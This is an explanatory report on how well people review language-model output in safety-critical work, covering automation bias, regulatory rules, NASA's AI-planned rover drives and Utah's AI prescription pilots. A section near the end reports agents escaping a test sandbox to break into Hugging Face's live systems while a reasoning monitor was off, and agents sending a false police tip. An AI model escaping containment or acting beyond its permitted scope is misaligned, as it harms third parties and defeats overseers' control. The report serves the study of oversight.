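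Sources can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, but correct references to the OSHA rule could make the faulty pump list convincing in the same way.

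Written reasoning has a better record than explanations in general. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model. Those who saw only its answers were 5 points more accurate, but that gain was uncertain. The step-by-step explanations did not clearly help radiologists reject bad advice. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with these explanations and 25% to 31% of the time with answers alone. Part of the gain may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not.

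Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard science and mathematics questions that they mostly could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each of five formats. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. When shown arguments for and against the answer instead, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call reasoning text persuasive but not informative. That is harsher than these figures justify, since both formats led to the same overall accuracy of 60.4%. For a pump, though, accepting a bad list is much worse than rejecting a good one, so the two-sided format looks more suitable.

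People's preferences are a poor guide to which format best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had laid out in six formats. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text. When the text split the problem into subproblems, they located 90.5% but also wrongly reported errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for plain text. The planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises, so the results don't show which format best reveals a missing step.

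### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers tend to check the steps they are shown. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error.

| Error in the reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
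| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions because they leave nothing on the page to see. A fitter who knows isolation procedures well might beat the 39% found for moral reasoning, which has no standard list of steps to check against. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' unaltered reasoning.

Fluent, confident text makes errors harder to spot. When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "without doubt", people reported fewer errors, though they did not report trusting the system more. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often explained that its process looked reasonable. One task was to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and made one up, and only three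 of the six people who reviewed those runs noticed. Readers also struggle to tell which steps determined an answer and which only look important.

People defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sometimes the reviewer does not see the faulty part. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. A supervisor who reads "close the suction valve" can't tell that the command will close the valve on the neighboring pump.

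People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something overlook it more often if it seldom appears. In most of these experiments, at least 30% of the cases contained an error, so they provide little evidence about how well a reviewer does when they almost never encounter one.

### Three bad lists in 10,000

Suppose one list in 1,000 is bad and reviewers catch 70% of the bad ones. In 10,000 approvals:

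bad lists = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

bad lists that pass = 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3

Review has cut the rate of bad lists by more than two thirds, but the rate is still three times as high as 1 in 10,000. If the faults are missing steps and reviewers notice only 39% of them, six bad lists in 10,000 get through instead of three. A second reviewer who independently caught 70% of the remaining bad lists would reduce the three to about one, but two people reading the same fluent list are likely to miss some of the same faults.

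A supervisor who reads 20 lists a day sees a bad one about once every 50 working days. The lowest false-alarm rate that Lim and colleagues measured was 7.7% of good lists. At that rate, a supervisor who reads 10,000 lists would object to about 770 good ones and catch seven bad ones. More than 99% of the objections would be mistaken, so the supervisor would probably learn to object less.

### Ways to improve review

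If a supervisor writes down the necessary steps before opening the assistant's list, the missing pressure check shows up as a line with no match. The evidence for forming an opinion first is mixed, at least in diagnosis. Chanda's physicians answered before they saw the model's answer, yet when the model was wrong they gave up a right answer about a third of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with a model than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Comparing two lists should help more with omissions than comparing two diagnoses, but none of these experiments tested that.

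Listing a task's requirements has not clearly made people better at judging an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first showed 12 people the work alongside a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 65% of the wrong answers with the list and 39% with a flowchart of the process, though the tasks differed between formats. The researchers then built the list into a fuller display and tested it on 12 new people. Correct judgments rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much in a group that size. People who spotted an error did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

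The ticks on that checklist were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A plant can avoid this by writing the checklist from the OSHA rule and its own procedures and leaving each box empty until the supervisor has found the matching step.

Deliberate errors could help if real ones are too rare to keep reviewers alert. Airport security uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and records whether the screener notices. If the plant slipped in one faulty list for every 50, a supervisor reading 20 a day would meet one every two or three days. The plant would also learn how often its reviewers miss such faults. If they caught 70 out of 100 of these lists, their true catch rate for such faults would probably lie between 60% and 78%. If a supervisor approved one of the faulty lists, a program would have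 to withdraw it before it reached a fitter. None of these experiments tested whether deliberate errors keep plan reviewers alert.

Other tools direct the reviewer to the doubtful step. For the pump, such a tool might show "assumes that draining removes all pressure", which a supervisor can challenge. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for tools that look for both the important choices an agent made without telling the user and the evidence that would let the user check them. But a reviewer may skip whatever the tool does not flag.

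Reviewers can also give each plan more attention if they have fewer to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to how risky and reversible an action is, since people cannot approve every action a long-running agent takes. An agent can read a gauge without approval, but it has to ask before unbolting a casing.

### Little evidence from real control rooms

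Research on human oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials with doctors used written cases, not live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is an exception because it reports a trial in real clinics. The researchers could not tell which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong report.

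None of these experiments tested trained operators in a working control room. Operators may do better than the participants because they know the plant and have seen what goes wrong there. But they may do worse when alarms are sounding, a shift is about to end and several agents are waiting for approval. Many of the experiments also used older models. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot, and reviewers would get less practice at finding them.

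## What do regulators and operators demand in practice?

Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power wrote most of their rules for software that engineers design and can read. An organisation that wants to use a language model in these fields therefore has to work out what evidence the rules require and whether the model's breakdown of a task can provide it.

### Aviation: a link for every requirement

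DO-178C, published in 2011 by the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, is the main standard for aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to meet their rules. For software whose failure could have serious effects, developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also link requirements to tests. By following the links from requirements to code, developers can find missing functions, just as going from the OSHA rule to the assistant's list reveals the missing pressure check. Working back from the code also reveals functions that no requirement calls for.

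Engineers can use a language model to draft code on the ground under this system, because they can trace and test its draft as they would a colleague's. DO-178C requires them to qualify a software tool, or show that it is dependable, only if they want to skip or reduce the checks on its output. A model that breaks down tasks during the flight could not meet the tracing rule, because engineers would have to trace each requirement into the network, and no engineer can say which weights implement a given requirement.

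EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning offers a substitute, called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will work, then show that their data cover those conditions and that the trained system performs well enough in them. The guidance covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, but not yet more autonomous ones. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first set of formal rules. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates models that developers freeze before use from models that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with low-risk uses.

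A frozen language model would fall on the easier side of the FAA's line. Learning assurance would still be difficult because requests in ordinary language can be about almost anything, and developers can hardly show that their data cover that range. An advisory system limited to a fixed set of tasks would have a better chance of meeting the requirement, especially if a conventional program checked each plan.

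### Medicine: a basis that a doctor can review

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts some software that advises health professionals from the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails this condition has to meet the device rules.

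Whether a language model can meet the condition depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a model can supply them by citing a guideline and the patient's test results, which a doctor can check without knowing anything about the network. If it means the process that produced the recommendation, no current model can supply it. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a doctor who can check the recommendation doesn't have to trust the model.

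A developer could support its case with a trial in which doctors receive some wrong recommendations and have to find them. The doctors might miss many of these errors, given how often radiologists accepted a model's wrong diagnoses.

### Nuclear power: two separate arguments

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two lines of argument for a computer-based safety system. The first is that its makers followed sound practice at every stage, from the specification to the finished system. The second rests on independent testing and analysis of the finished system. A language model can't fully meet the first expectation because nobody wrote a specification from which its behaviour follows. Independent testing and analysis can't make up for this when the required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing.

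In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. It ties the amount of scrutiny to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. Under that approach, a plant could use a model to draft maintenance paperwork if it kept its existing checks. A model that could open valves in a reactor's cooling system would need a conventional protection system that keeps the reactor safe whatever the model does. Most of the evidence would then be about that system.

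### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many fields, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or the safety of gas and electricity supply. Others are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

No high-risk system has to meet these duties yet, because the EU postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery.

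| Duty | What a language model system could offer | What would still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records: the system logs events automatically throughout its life | Requests, documents read, tool calls, results and model version | Which of these caused a particular step |
| Transparency: users can interpret the output and use it properly | Instructions with tested accuracy and known weaknesses | A dependable account of why the model wrote a step |
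| Human oversight: people can understand the system's limits, and override or stop it | A trained supervisor with the authority and time to refuse a plan | Proof that the supervisor notices bad plans |

None of these duties requires anyone to read the model's internal computation, so a system built on a language model could probably meet them. The duty to keep records is the easiest to meet. After an accident with the pump, engineers could check the log to see whether the assistant had read an entry describing the pump as depressurised, then test whether that entry affected its output.

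Human oversight is the hardest requirement to demonstrate. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, so putting a person in front of a screen with a stop button isn't enough. A plant could deliberately give its supervisors some faulty lists and use the share they catch as evidence.

A separate, voluntary code of practice covers general-purpose models, which a company might use to build a maintenance assistant. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers who sign the code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers the developer's evaluations, its safety measures and the findings of outside evaluators. It also includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that outsiders can judge the work.

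Five samples can show what an evaluation was like, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that five random samples include a failure is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

TNW connects these reports to a request in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to publish how well people can monitor their models and to consider this when deciding whether to release one. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand information, order changes and impose fines, as HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports. But a Model Report covers the model in general, so a plant can't use it to check whether the lists for its own pumps are safe.

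### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that a language model had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover picks up new instructions. A mistake can end a mission, and an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

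Anthropic's Claude planned these two drives. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers.

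Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its projected positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

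The engineers could check the plan without knowing why Claude had chosen it, because they could judge whether each waypoint was in a safe place. The change at the sand ripples also shows why it helps for a reviewer to have different information, since a second model looking at the same orbital images might have accepted the same path.

The rover's own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints, is easier to inspect than Claude's choices, which planners had no comparable tool to explain. For the rover, NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows planners why it chose one path over the others.

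Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve their route-planning time. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in the result, but NASA's account of the drives agrees with Anthropic's. Two successes are also very little evidence of reliability, since by the calculation used for clean test records they only rule out failure rates above about 78%. The team had reason to trust these routes because it had checked them, and it would have to check the next one too.

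### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The app then produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

Utah's AI pilot for acne prescriptions leaves little room for serious error. The system prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle any other medication, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne are also referred to a doctor.

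Physicians review fewer prescriptions as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
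| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | None given |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

These targets can reveal a bad system, but meeting them can't show that serious harm is rare. If one patient in 200 suffered a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Even after 500 patients without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate would be 0.6%. The agreement figure may also make the system look better than it is, because the physicians see its prescription before they judge it. In the third stage, a wrong prescription that leads to no complaint has only a 10% chance of being reviewed by a physician.

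Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That figure means little without the number of errors. The better reason to accept the remaining uncertainty is that most mistakes with a mild skin treatment are easy to notice and correct. Patients have weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time.

The state's contract with the company mostly covers conduct and responsibility. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for twelve months and only for the services in the company's proposal. The company must follow its safety protocol, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm the system causes. The state also specifies in the agreement that it does not endorse the technology.

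Federal law still applies. The FDA exempts software that lets users review the basis for its recommendations, but only if the software is for health professionals and does not analyse medical images. Nolla's app deals directly with patients and analyses images of their faces, so it does not appear to qualify.

Utah had already faced objections to an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter objecting to the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement late (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).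 The state replied the next day that this was a controlled test in which a physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Proposals for clinical pilots now go to independent clinicians and a working group of the medical board, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first results from the renewal pilot show that whether a system meets a target can depend on how the target is defined. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second physician reviewed them. With a 95% target like Nolla's, the system would have failed before the second review and passed after it. It also referred 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate.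 Unnecessary referrals take up time, but they are safer than wrong renewals.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI had a program that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not running on this test. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes a report in which OpenAI estimates that the program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own tool, and nobody can rerun the event to check the estimate. Still, a day's warning would have given people time to stop the agents, even if the program provided no information about the computation behind the text.

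OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed similar serious failures within a few weeks, according to LawAI, a research institute. In one of Anthropic's cases, agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and deleting the agents' files afterwards cannot undo that.

### Why some uses get permission

Thomas and Wagner sort the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how much the model does on its own, how much harm it could cause, and how well people can observe its output. The Mars drives and the Utah pilot both do well by these measures, because in each the model had one narrow task and produced output an expert could judge on its merits. Neither NASA's account nor Utah's published conditions mention any examination of the model's internal computation.

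NASA's engineers checked everything before the rover moved, so the Mars drives did not depend on mistakes being reversible. A rover stuck in sand may stay there for good. In the second stage in Utah, however, a physician may not see a prescription until a week after the patient gets it, which is acceptable only because the patient can usually stop the treatment without lasting harm. Opening a pump is more like the Mars drives, because a review a week after the fitter has unbolted the casing is too late to help the fitter.

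The OpenAI agents were also supposed to have a narrow scope, but that limit depended on a sandbox they could escape, and the monitor that might have caught them was off. A limit on scope has to hold when the model does something unexpected. A plant could leave its assistant unconnected to the valves, which is much safer than connecting it and instructing it not to use them.

These cases show that a model can be approved without insight into how it works. But two successes and one failure are a small sample, and NASA and Utah may have started with tasks that are easy to check. The same safeguards may not be enough for a task with many steps and no clear right answer.

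### Accountability without visible reasons

When an agent causes harm, someone has to establish who is responsible. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to examine a system for greater capability.

Much of the law depends on what a person knew or intended. A supervisor who sees that a pressure check is missing and signs anyway has done something worse than one who overlooks it. Courts use messages, notes and testimony to tell the two apart. An agent's written reasoning, where it is informative, can provide similar evidence. Without it, a court might see that an agent entered another company's systems but have no way to tell whether it was pursuing a forbidden goal or had mistaken the systems for part of a test. This evidence matters even more if developers design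 agents to obey human laws, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, because it is hard to check from an agent's actions alone whether it obeys a law about intent.

Even with monitoring, a company could escape criminal liability for harm its AI system causes. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company can commit most crimes only through a person with a guilty mind. In the United States that person can be any employee acting for the company, while in England it has to be a senior manager. An AI system is neither. Its reasoning text might prove that staff ignored a warning, but if no person did anything wrong, even a perfect record of the system's reasoning would not make the company guilty of those crimes.

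Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues instead that the law does not need to find intentions in AI. Rules about intent protect people's freedom. American libel law, for example, requires public figures to prove "actual malice" so that fear of lawsuits does not silence debate. A language model has no such freedom to protect, so it is better compared to a defective product. The law should make those who design and use the model pay for the harm it does, so that they have a reason to prevent it.

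This is a strong reply on compensation. An injured fitter should not have to prove what went on inside a neural network, and Utah's ban on excluding liability follows the same logic. But several parties may share the blame for a faulty list, including the model's developer, the company that built the assistant, whoever wrote the false log entry and the supervisor who approved the job. A court needs to know what led to the omission to divide the compensation fairly among them, and logs and reasoning text can help even when they are incomplete.

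Liability also takes effect only after harm has occurred, and only up to what a company can pay. A court could make the company compensate the fitter without learning why the pressure check was missing, but the plant's operators would still have to find the cause before they could trust the next list.
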